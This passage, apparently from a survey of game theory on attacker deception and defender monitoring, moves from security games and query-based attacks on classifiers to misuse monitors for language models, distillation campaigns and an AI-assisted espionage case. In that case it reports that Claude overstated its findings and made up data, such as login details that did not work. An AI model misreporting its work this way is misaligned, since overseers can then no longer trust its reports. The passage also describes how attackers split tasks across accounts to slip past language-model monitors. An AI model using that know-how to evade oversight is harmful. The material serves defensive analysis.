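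### Revealing part of a secret

The attacker may do best to reveal some of its information but not all of it. In another of Renault's examples, the two games are again equally likely and the uninformed player has three actions. Each cell shows the informed player's payoff in game a and then in game b:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | 2 or −2 |
| Bottom | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | −2 or 2 |

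If the informed player reveals the game, the opponent plays middle in game a and left in game b, and the payoff is 0 in either game. If the informed player ignores its information, the opponent plays right, and the average payoff is 0.

Suppose instead that the informed player picks one row at the start and always plays it. In game a it picks top with probability 3/4, and in game b it picks top with probability 1/4. An opponent who sees top assigns probability 3/4 to game a. Under this belief, top gives the informed player an average payoff of 3 against left and 1 against middle or right. The same reasoning holds for bottom, so the informed player's average payoff is at least 1.

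Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all these cases. Let p be the probability that the uninformed player assigns to the first game, and let u(p) be the value of the game if the informed player ignores its information. For the two servers, u(p) = p(1 − p). The long-run value of the repeated game is the height of the *concave envelope* of u at the initial probability. The concave envelope is the lowest concave curve that never falls below u, and it has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of u's graph.

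The string appears because the informed player can shift its opponent's belief up or down, but the resulting beliefs must average to the initial one. In the three-column game, u is 0 at p = 1/2 and 1 at both p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. The string joins the two peaks and passes over p = 1/2 at a height of 1. With the two servers, the curve has no dips, so the string lies on it and the attacker gains nothing by revealing information.

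In a game of limited length, the attacker can earn a little more. Renault's bound for the two servers is 1/4 + 1/√T for a game of T rounds, which is 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000. The attacker can profit from its information only by making its actions depend on the secret, and the more they depend on it, the more they shift the defender's belief. Since the belief has to stay between 0 and 1, it can't keep shifting by large amounts.

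The attacker also earns more if the secret changes. Suppose the data stay on the same server from one round to the next with probability α, and the attacker always knows where they are. Renault reports a long-run value of α/(4α − 1) for α between 1/2 and 2/3. The value is 0.4 at α = 2/3 and 0.5 at α = 1/2, where the defender can learn nothing about the current location from past attacks.

### A defence without beliefs

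The defender would have to know the attacker's strategy to update its beliefs correctly. Renault describes a method, due to Kohlberg (1975), that avoids this requirement by keeping the defender's loss low in every game it might be playing.

With two servers, the defender keeps two running figures. One is the share of rounds in which the attacker attacked server 1 while it was unguarded, which is what the defender has lost per round if the data are there. The other is the same share for server 2. The defender can calculate both from the record of actions. It then compares each figure with the target of 1/4:

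- If both are above 1/4, it guards each server with a probability proportional to that server's excess. With figures of 0.31 and 0.27, the excesses are 0.06 and 0.02, so it guards server 1 with probability 0.75.
- If only one is above 1/4, it guards that server.
- If neither is above 1/4, it can guard either.

The expected average loss is then at most 1/4 plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T, wherever the data are and however the attacker behaves. The attacker can't mislead this defender about where the data are because the defender never forms a belief about it.

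Aumann and Maschler's theorem requires the informed player to know what its opponent initially believes. Sorin and Zamir's *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (1985) shows that without this knowledge, the game may have no value, meaning that the most one player can guarantee itself is less than the lowest payoff the other can hold it to.

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the uninformed player with a series of players who each care about only a short stretch of the game. The theorem still holds under perfect monitoring, but under imperfect monitoring the informed player can sometimes earn more than in the original model.

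Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) consider payoffs that no finite number of rounds can affect, such as a payoff that depends only on whether the breaches ever stop. The informed player can still guarantee the height of the string, but the paper gives an example in which the game has no value, so a defender can't always guarantee holding an informed attacker to that height.

### Learning what an attacker wants from what it attacks

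In Aumann and Maschler's model, the attacker gains what the defender loses, but the defender can't see its own payoffs. In *security games*, by contrast, the defender usually knows what it would lose at each target, but the attacker's gain may not match that loss.

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a plan that guards each target with a certain probability. The attacker studies the plan and chooses a target without knowing where the guards will be on the day. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) mention scheduling systems based on this model at Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service.

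A defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try out a series of plans and watch which target the attacker picks each time. Several learning algorithms do this, on the assumption that the attacker always picks the target that is best for it. Gan and colleagues show what happens if it doesn't. In their example, one guard protects two targets. Each cell shows the attacker's payoff and then the defender's:

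| | Guard at A | Guard at B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Attack B | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the defender knows these payoffs, it guards A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target. The model assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, because the defender could always break the tie itself by slightly reducing the guard on the target it would rather have attacked. The attacker therefore attacks A, and the defender loses 0.25.

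Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1 to it, and that in one round the defender guards A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. An honest attacker would expect 1.2 from A and 0.6 from B, so it would attack A. The deceptive attacker attacks B, as it would if A were really worth 1, and gives up an expected 0.6 in that round.

After enough such trials, the defender concludes that both targets are worth 1 to the attacker and guards each half the time. The attacker then attacks A and earns 1.5, twice what it would earn by acting honestly, while the defender's loss doubles to 0.5. Attacking A is also consistent with the false payoffs, since they make A and B equally attractive. The defender therefore can't tell this attacker from an honest one with those payoffs, however long it watches.

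In effect, the attacker has misled the defender into believing that the game is zero-sum.

### Why zero-sum is such a good lie

Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to a maximin strategy, its best plan for the worst case. The reasoning is short:

1. Whatever payoffs the defender believes in, it won't settle for less than its maximin payoff, because it could get at least that much without knowing anything about the attacker. In the example this is −0.5.
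2. So at whichever target it expects an attack, it must keep enough protection to secure that payoff. In the example, it must guard the target at least half the time.
3. There is a maximin plan that gives no target more protection than this. The attacker can then pick the target it really likes best, at the lowest level of protection it could hope for.

If the defender's maximin plan guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, pretending to have zero-sum payoffs is one of the attacker's best lies. Every other equally good lie leads the defender to the same plan. The attacker may need a different lie if the defender has other information that rules out zero-sum payoffs, but these are usually the most believable payoffs in a contest between an attacker and a defender.

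The deception cancels what the defender hoped to gain by learning, but the defender still receives at least its maximin payoff. A defender that assumed a zero-sum game from the start would have chosen the same plan.

Gan and colleagues leave out the payoff the attacker loses by lying during the learning phase. In the trial above, the attacker gave up 0.6 once to gain an extra 0.75 in every later round, so the loss hardly matters if the game is long. Gan and colleagues also assume that the attacker keeps up its pretence. In some games it could gain even more by dropping the pretence at the end, but the defender would notice the change.

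In *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, Nguyen and Xu (2019) study the same basic trick, in which the attacker pretends to have different payoffs. They also find significant losses for the defender in their experiments.

### Making honesty pay

The lie works because the defender always plays the best plan for the payoffs it has learned. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender should instead commit in advance to a *policy*, a rule that assigns a plan to each set of payoffs the defender might learn.

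Suppose the defender in the example learns that the game is zero-sum and guards A with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.49. An attacker with the false payoffs would prefer B, so the pretender must also attack B or reveal that it is pretending. It earns 0.51 by attacking B, less than the 0.75 it would earn by being honest.

The defender should adjust its plan only when the game appears to be zero-sum. If it also made the adjustment after learning the attacker's true payoffs, guarding the targets with probabilities 0.75 and 0.24, an honest attacker would switch to B and the defender would lose 0.76 instead of 0.25. If the defender knows that the attacker has either the true payoffs in the example or zero-sum ones, adjusting only in the zero-sum case gives the attacker with the true payoffs no reason to lie. The defender then loses an extra 0.01 if the game really is zero-sum.

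When more payoffs are possible, the attacker can tell a different lie, such as pretending that A is worth 1.1. If the defender has no special response to this, it guards A with probability 0.52, and the attacker earns about 1.43. A good policy therefore has to consider every payoff the attacker might imitate.

To compare policies, Gan and colleagues shift all payoffs so that none is negative, then divide the defender's payoff by what it would get if the attacker were honest. A policy's *efficiency* is the lowest such ratio over all possible attackers. They don't use the defender's worst payoff because it would hide most differences between policies, since no policy can get more than the maximin payoff from an attacker whose payoffs really are zero-sum. If the attacker in the example could have either the true or the zero-sum payoffs, playing the learned plan unchanged has an efficiency of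 0.5/0.75, or 67%, compared with 98% for the adjusted policy.

Given a finite list of possible attackers, the algorithm finds the most efficient policy in a reasonable number of steps. Under this policy, no attacker on the list can gain by lying.

They propose a simpler rule for a defender without such a list. The defender uses the plan it has learned, but makes tiny random adjustments that determine which of the equally attractive targets the attacker will choose. The adjustments favour targets where the defender loses less. An honest attacker doesn't mind, since the targets are equally good for it, but a liar can no longer count on attacking its favourite. In the example, an attacker that feigns zero-sum payoffs would have to attack A half the time and B half the time, for an average of 1. This is less than 1.5 but still more than 0.75, so the rule weakens the incentive to lie without removing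 it.

Gan and colleagues tested these ideas on randomly generated games, typically with 100 possible attackers. When they generated all the attackers at random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When they added an attacker with zero-sum payoffs, the defender that ignored deception did much worse. The best policy stayed highly efficient and sometimes earned the defender almost as much as it would have got against honest attackers. The simpler rule usually performed better than ignoring deception but worse than the best policy.

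These results mainly help a defender that can list the attackers it might face. Gan and colleagues give the example of poaching, where the payoffs depend on which animal products the poachers want. The attacker also has to know the policy, since otherwise it has no reason to stop lying. A defender could avoid manipulation by not learning from attacks and instead using a plan that allows for a range of attacker payoffs, but such a plan is weaker than one based on correct information.

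### Deception over a few rounds

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, study a defender that learns during the game and expects the attacker to try to mislead it. Chance first picks the attacker's *type*, which determines what the attacker would gain or lose at each target. The attacker knows its type, but the defender knows only each type's probability. In every round the defender assigns its guards and the attacker simultaneously picks a target. Both then see what the other did, so monitoring is perfect. The defender's payoffs don't depend on the attacker's type, so measuring them more carefully wouldn't help the defender identify it.

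After each attack, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the attacker's type. Suppose there are two equally likely types, one that gains most from attacking target A and another that gains most from attacking B. If the first type attacks B 40% of the time to mislead the defender, and the second always attacks B, then after an attack on B the probability that the attacker prefers A is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. A defender that allows for deception therefore keeps some protection at A, while one that assumes attackers always attack their preferred target would be certain that the attacker prefers B.

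Nguyen and colleagues look for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response from every point that the game reaches, and the defender's beliefs follow from the attacker's strategy by Bayes' rule. They prove that there is always one in which both players' choices depend only on past attacks, not on where the guards were. Computing the equilibrium is slow. It took more than 24 minutes for a game with three rounds and five targets.

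In experiments with random payoffs, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the attacker passed up the target that was best for it in the current round:

- It lied most when the defender was unsure of its type. If the defender was already nearly certain, a lie could do little to change its mind.
- It lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had nearly enough guards to protect them all.
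- In three-round games, it lied somewhat more in the first round than it did in two-round games, because it had longer to benefit.

Another experiment compared three pairs of players across 220 games, each with three rounds, five targets and two attacker types. When the attacker lied and the defender assumed its attacks were honest, the attacker gained significantly and the defender lost significantly, compared with games in which the attacker was honest. Both effects were much smaller when the defender allowed for lies. These results assume that the defender knows every possible attacker type and its probability, which is a demanding assumption for a real defender.

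An attacker doesn't always gain from deception. Nguyen and colleagues also consider a version with two targets, two types and one guard, in which the defender announces its plan before each round. If the defender doesn't choose its plan at random, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always picks the best target for the current round. This is consistent with the example of Gan and colleagues, which also has two targets and one guard. The defender in that example follows its learning algorithm without considering that the attacker might lie, while in equilibrium the defender anticipates the attacker's strategy. The result shows only that an honest equilibrium exists, and there could be other equilibria.

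### A learner that practises against itself

*Playing to Learn Better* (Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick, 2020) uses beliefs about attacker types to defend a text classifier. The defender has three versions of a neural network that classifies online reviews as positive or negative. It trained one version on ordinary reviews and hardened the other two against reviews in which an attacker had replaced one or two characters. The hardened versions take more resources to run, so the defender wants to use them only when necessary. An attacker's type is the number of characters it changes, from none to three.

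The defender learns how common each type is by playing repeated games against a simulated attacker. After each series of moves, it updates its estimates, either by counting how often each type has appeared or by Bayes' rule. In the experiments, after six series, the estimated probabilities were within about 5% of the true ones on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The defender also got a better overall payoff than it would have by always using the most hardened version. Its accuracy was similar for most types, though it fell from 75.0% to 72.2% when attackers changed three characters.

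The simulated attacker draws its type from fixed probabilities, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work against an attacker trying to mislead it. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary could use suboptimal, "low and slow" strategies to misguide the learner. For example, the attacker could send unaltered reviews until the defender relied on the least hardened version, then start sending reviews with three characters changed. The least hardened version labels 68.1% of such reviews correctly, compared with 75.0% for the most hardened one, so the deception would lower the defender's accuracy by about seven percentage points until it adapted.

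## Deployed model services that see queries but not gains

The operator of a real service often sees less than the defenders in the deception games did. It records the queries that reach its machines but has to guess who sent them, what else the senders did and whether any of it helped them.

### A queue of alerts

*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) models a defender with a partial view, who runs a security centre where analysts inspect alerts from network-monitoring software. Most alerts are false alarms. About 1,919 arrive in an average hour, and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920. The defender can call in extra analysts for up to 2,400 more inspections an hour, but for no more than 28,800 over two weeks. The attacker has its own budget of additional alerts, which it sends to lengthen the queue.

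The state of the game consists of the backlog, the number of hours left, the defender's remaining inspections and the attacker's remaining alerts. The attacker sees all of this and both sides' past actions. The defender doesn't see the attacker's actions or its remaining alerts. It gets a signal instead, which is the new backlog:

b′ = b − d + a + A − Z.

Here b is the old backlog, d is the number of extra inspections, a is the number of alerts from the attacker, A is the number of ordinary alerts, and Z is the number that the regular analysts inspected.

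Suppose the backlog grows by 60 in an hour when the defender called nobody in. The attacker may have sent 60 alerts or none. Ordinary arrivals vary from hour to hour with a standard deviation of √1,919, or about 44, so a rise of at least 60 happens by chance in roughly one hour in twelve. A rise of 2,400 would leave little doubt that the attacker had sent alerts.

The defender does know its own payoff. Its loss for an hour is 0 if the backlog after the extra inspections is at most 1,175 alerts (about an hour's wait) and 1 if the backlog is at least 4,350 (about four hours). In between, the loss rises linearly. The attacker's payoff for the whole game is the highest hourly loss, and the defender's is minus that, so the game is zero-sum. If the backlog peaks at 2,000, the defender gets −0.26 and can infer that the attacker got 0.26. The image service had the opposite problem. It stored the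 attacker's pictures but couldn't measure a payoff without the right label.

The defender can't tell exactly how many alerts the attacker has left. Even if it knows the attacker's starting budget, chance variation in ordinary arrivals makes its estimate uncertain by about 440 alerts after 100 hours.

### Managing the queue without seeing the attacker

The defender can do well without this information. Shah and colleagues use a 2016 theorem to show that the game has a minimax value even though the attacker sees more. If the regular analysts always work at full speed, the value depends heavily on the two budgets:

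- If the attacker has over 4,800 more alerts than the defender has extra inspections, the defender can't guarantee more than −0.95, which is close to the worst possible payoff of −1.
- If the attacker's budget is no larger than the defender's, the defender can guarantee about −0.3 with a simple rule. Whenever the backlog exceeds 1,500, it calls in enough analysts to bring it back to 1,500. The rule needs no estimate of what the attacker did.

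Shah and colleagues also tested a more complicated policy that US defence agencies might adopt. An earlier project had trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, against a simulated attacker that behaved at random. Shah and colleagues trained new attackers specifically to beat the finished policy, then simulated each contest 500 times:

| Attacker | Waiting time for an inspection |
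| --- | --- |
| Same budget as the defender, with a daily limit | Never over two hours |
| Same budget, no daily limit | Under two hours 97% of the time, never over three |
| 10% larger budget, with a daily limit | Over four hours 22% of the time |
| Daily limit, alerts in batches of 30 instead of 60 | Over four hours 12% of the time |

The policy held up surprisingly well against attackers with the same budget. The last row shows a weakness caused by the model. An extra analyst has to stay for at least 15 minutes, which is enough for 60 inspections, so the defender can only add inspections in multiples of 60. The original model applied the same restriction to the attacker, who has no reason to follow it. By using smaller batches, the attacker triggered more extra inspections than the number of alerts it used, until the defender ran out of them.

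Shah and colleagues then added games against this attacker to the training and retrained the policy. Waiting times stayed under two hours 95% of the time, and a search for other harmful attackers found none. The search could only find attackers that the same learning method can discover, so others may exist. Still, the hidden actions seem to have hurt the defender less than the wrong assumption about which actions the attacker could take.

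The zero-sum payoffs also depend on a simplification. An attacker that floods the queue presumably wants to delay the alert about a real break-in. If the break-in fails, a four-hour backlog is worth little to the attacker, but the attacker still receives the full payoff of 1 in the model.

### Detecting a search for errors

An image classifier has no backlog to watch, but its operator can look for signs of an attack in progress. Attackers who can't see inside a classifier often send it many slightly different versions of one picture to find out which changes push it towards a wrong label. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for such sequences. Their method is *stateful* because its verdict on a query depends on earlier queries:

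1. The service keeps each user's recent queries for a limited time. A neural network compresses every picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists.
2. For each new query, the service finds the k most similar queries in that user's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the query as part of an attack.
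4. The service closes the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries, which makes it harder for the attacker to work out when it was caught.

The compression matters because rotating a picture slightly can change nearly every pixel without changing what the picture shows, so comparing pixels directly would make the rotated version look new.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the method would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures if someone sent the whole CIFAR-10 training set in random order. At that rate, a service with a million honest queries a day would have 1,000 false alarms a day. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

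The measure of success is the number of accounts the attacker has to open before it finds an error, assuming each account costs something. In the notation used earlier, the defence raises H(a), the attacker's private cost. The service can count the accounts it has closed, but it can't tell from the log whether the attack worked. An attacker that stops after 5,000 queries may have succeeded or given up.

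Blacklight, a 2022 system, reduces each queried picture to a set of short codes and looks for overlaps with all users' past queries in a shared database. *AdvQDet* (2024) points out that comparing queries across users protects Blacklight against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. But honest users also send similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which Blacklight and AdvQDet might both mistake for an attack. A service can reduce such mistakes by requiring a closer match, but then it misses more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that result from this trade-off.

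Later work found defences of this kind weaker against attackers who adapt to them.

### Monitors for language models

Similarity is a less useful clue when people misuse a language model, because the parts of a harmful task may have little in common. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that monitoring across many separate conversations helps, but that attackers who split a task into parts can still often avoid detection.

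In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts. It scores how suspicious each conversation looks, then groups conversations on similar subjects. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model is used to check them together for whether they belong to one attack.

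They tested the monitor on simulated traffic with 100 ordinary conversations for every one that belonged to an attack. It caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that read each conversation separately and refused requests in the same number of ordinary conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

Both monitors refused something in 1.47% of ordinary conversations, or about 400 when 272 harmful conversations were mixed with 27,200 ordinary ones. Comparing accounts had a larger advantage when there was less ordinary traffic. Brown and colleagues state that their monitor doesn't solve the problem.

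*Magnet* (2026) also looks for misuse spread over separate sessions, but assumes that each attacker uses a single account. Its results therefore don't show how well a provider can recognise an attacker who uses several accounts.

### What a query log leaves out

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that accounts that pool their answers and accounts that don't can produce identical logs, so a provider can't always infer from its log who is working together or whether an attack succeeded. Shared payment details or information from other companies can help, but a model has to include these additional signals explicitly.

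A log also leaves out trials that the attacker runs elsewhere. Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that their method can't detect an attacker who trains a substitute classifier, finds a misleading picture with it and sends only that picture to the real service. Attackers can experiment in the same way on a language model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and may then need only one query to the provider's model. A level-2 defender that used the log to reconstruct what the attacker had learned would therefore miss most of the attacker's data.

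Providers may also have to delete what they saw, or may never store it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's defense keeps queries only for a limited time, partly for privacy. Some language-model services operate under *zero data retention*, meaning the provider doesn't keep the content of requests and answers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes biology research in which some requests went through such a service and others went to a competitor's model. Anthropic concludes that providers need to retain some data to identify misuse.

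Even with a complete log, a provider couldn't tell whether an answer was useful. In other biology cases in the same report, researchers used Claude to study toxins that could lead to either painkillers or poisons. Anthropic acknowledges that a provider can't reliably identify a user's intentions in such work. The provider also can't see whether the user ever makes the substance, or whether the substance works.

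### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission by sending the stronger model large numbers of requests and saving the replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed three such campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The campaigns together produced over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. These figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

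Anthropic noticed large volumes of repetitive requests aimed at a few valuable skills, such as programming and using software tools. Any one of these requests could easily have come from an ordinary customer. Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies using network addresses and other data attached to the requests, and sometimes information from other companies that had seen the same activity.

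MiniMax's campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, was the largest of the three. Anthropic detected it while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Providers probably can't hope for a much better view of an attacker's actions. The switch suggests that MiniMax preferred the newer model's answers, but it doesn't show how much those answers were worth.

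By September, Anthropic had attributed a campaign of over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic had earlier reported 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. If the earlier count was complete, the campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day up to 5 June and at least 2.2 million a day after that. Such a rise is possible, since Anthropic observed a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The totals would also fit if Anthropic later discovered that more of the early traffic came from Alibaba.

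An attacker may use many accounts, and matching accounts to attackers is even harder when several attackers share one. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in the Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic can infer something about the attacker's effort from the number of exchanges, but little about its gain. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used the transcripts to train three versions of its Qwen models. Alibaba's gain is the difference between those models and the ones it would otherwise have built, or the time and money it saved. To measure the gain, Anthropic would need a version of Qwen trained without Claude's answers. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can improve a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a large gain is plausible, but its size is unknown.

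Companies also use exchanges for different purposes. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days to the Chinese company Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. In another ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training, so it gained both a service to sell and material for its next model.

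A company can benefit without sending any queries. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. In Anthropic's log, those exchanges would appear only under the original users.

Anthropic's loss would be a poor substitute for the missing information. A provider loses money when customers switch to the copied model, which may happen months later and for other reasons as well. It also pays for the computing and the investigation, though it may have earned fees from the accounts. The following figures are invented, in millions of dollars:

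| | Attacker's gain | Provider's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answers save the attacker a year of research, and it sells its model where the provider has no customers | 50 | 3 |
| The answers are nearly useless, but the provider spends heavily on an investigation | 1 | 5 |

A provider that used its own loss to measure the attacker's gain would conclude that the attacker gained more from the second campaign. The first campaign is plausible because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company could gain customers there without taking any from Anthropic. Anthropic also warns that copied models may lack the original's safeguards. Much of the harm from missing safeguards would fall on other people, so it wouldn't be counted in the provider's loss or the attacker's gain.

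### An espionage campaign seen from one side

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code, a programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, closing accounts as it found them. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

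Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The log therefore contained much more about the attackers' actions than it would have if they had only asked for advice. Even so, Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, after the first intrusion had taken place.

The log was less reliable about whether the actions had worked. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that turned out not to work. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 of 30 attempted intrusions succeed, and the model reports success in 90% of the successful cases and 20% of the failed ones. On average, it would report 9.5 successes, of which 4.5 are real. A provider that trusted the reports would overestimate the attacker's success by a factor of about two.

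The attackers had to check Claude's claims, so they too had only a noisy measure of their success. But they could test a password by trying to log in, whereas Anthropic had to rely on its own investigation and on what the affected organisations might tell it.

Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. It found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. If those teams then worked without Claude, nothing they copied would appear in Anthropic's records. The value of the stolen information also depends on what a government does with it, perhaps years later.

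The provider can infer even less about the attacker's gain from its own loss here than in the distillation cases, because most of the harm falls on the organisations whose networks were breached. Suppose spies obtain secret plans in one intrusion and documents that were already public in another. Anthropic might spend the same amount investigating each. Even if the spies' gain equalled the victims' loss, Anthropic couldn't calculate their gain from its own payoff. It would need to know the victims' loss, and some victims may not know what was taken.

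### What a model of such a service has to specify

A game model of a deployed service must specify which *signals* each side receives. Monitoring is private, as in the photograph service. The provider's signals exclude data it may not keep and any trials the attacker runs on other models, while the attacker can tell when an account stops working. If the provider also receives reports that attacks succeeded, the model must include the probability of such a report after a success and after a failure, as in the espionage example.

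The game model also has to include the delay before the provider detects an attack. Suppose an attacker collects 100,000 answers a day and the provider takes ten days to distinguish the attacker from a busy customer. By then the attacker has a million answers, and closing the account doesn't recover them. Unlike in a standard repeated game, the attacker can play many rounds before the provider can respond to the first.

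Even a low rate of *linkage errors* can produce many mistakes. Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to one attacker. These 10 accounts form 45 pairs, and there are 499,455 other pairs. If the provider correctly links 80% of the attacker's pairs and wrongly links 0.1% of the others, it makes 36 correct links and about 499 false ones, so only about 7% of its links are correct. A provider that closed every linked account would shut out many honest customers.

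Finally, the model needs a *probability distribution over the attacker's payoffs*, as in adversarial risk analysis. The provider may not need one to decide whether to close an account, but it needs one to predict whether the attacker will come back. Suppose a new account costs an attacker $20 and the provider closes it after 1,000 answers, so each answer costs 2 cents. An attacker who values an answer at 1 cent will give up, while one who values it at 10 cents will keep opening accounts. To deter the second attacker, the provider would have to close accounts within 200 answers, which gives it less evidence and probably means more false alarms.

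An attacker's persistence reveals something about its payoff. If it keeps paying $20 for another 1,000 answers, it presumably values them at more than 2 cents each. Anthropic reports that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts after a ban, which suggests that the answers were worth more to it than the new accounts cost. That cost is only a minimum for the answers' value, and a low one if the accounts were cheap. An attacker that knows the provider is making these inferences might also give up early to appear less interested than it is.

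The provider probably bases its starting probabilities on attackers it has caught. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Like the app store's records, such a sample overrepresents attackers who are easy to catch. Suppose 800 of 1,000 malicious accounts belong to careless attackers, whom the provider catches 90% of the time, and 200 belong to careful ones, whom it catches 10% of the time. It will ban 720 accounts held by careless attackers and 20 held by careful ones. Careful attackers therefore hold less than 3% of the banned accounts but 20% of all the malicious ones.
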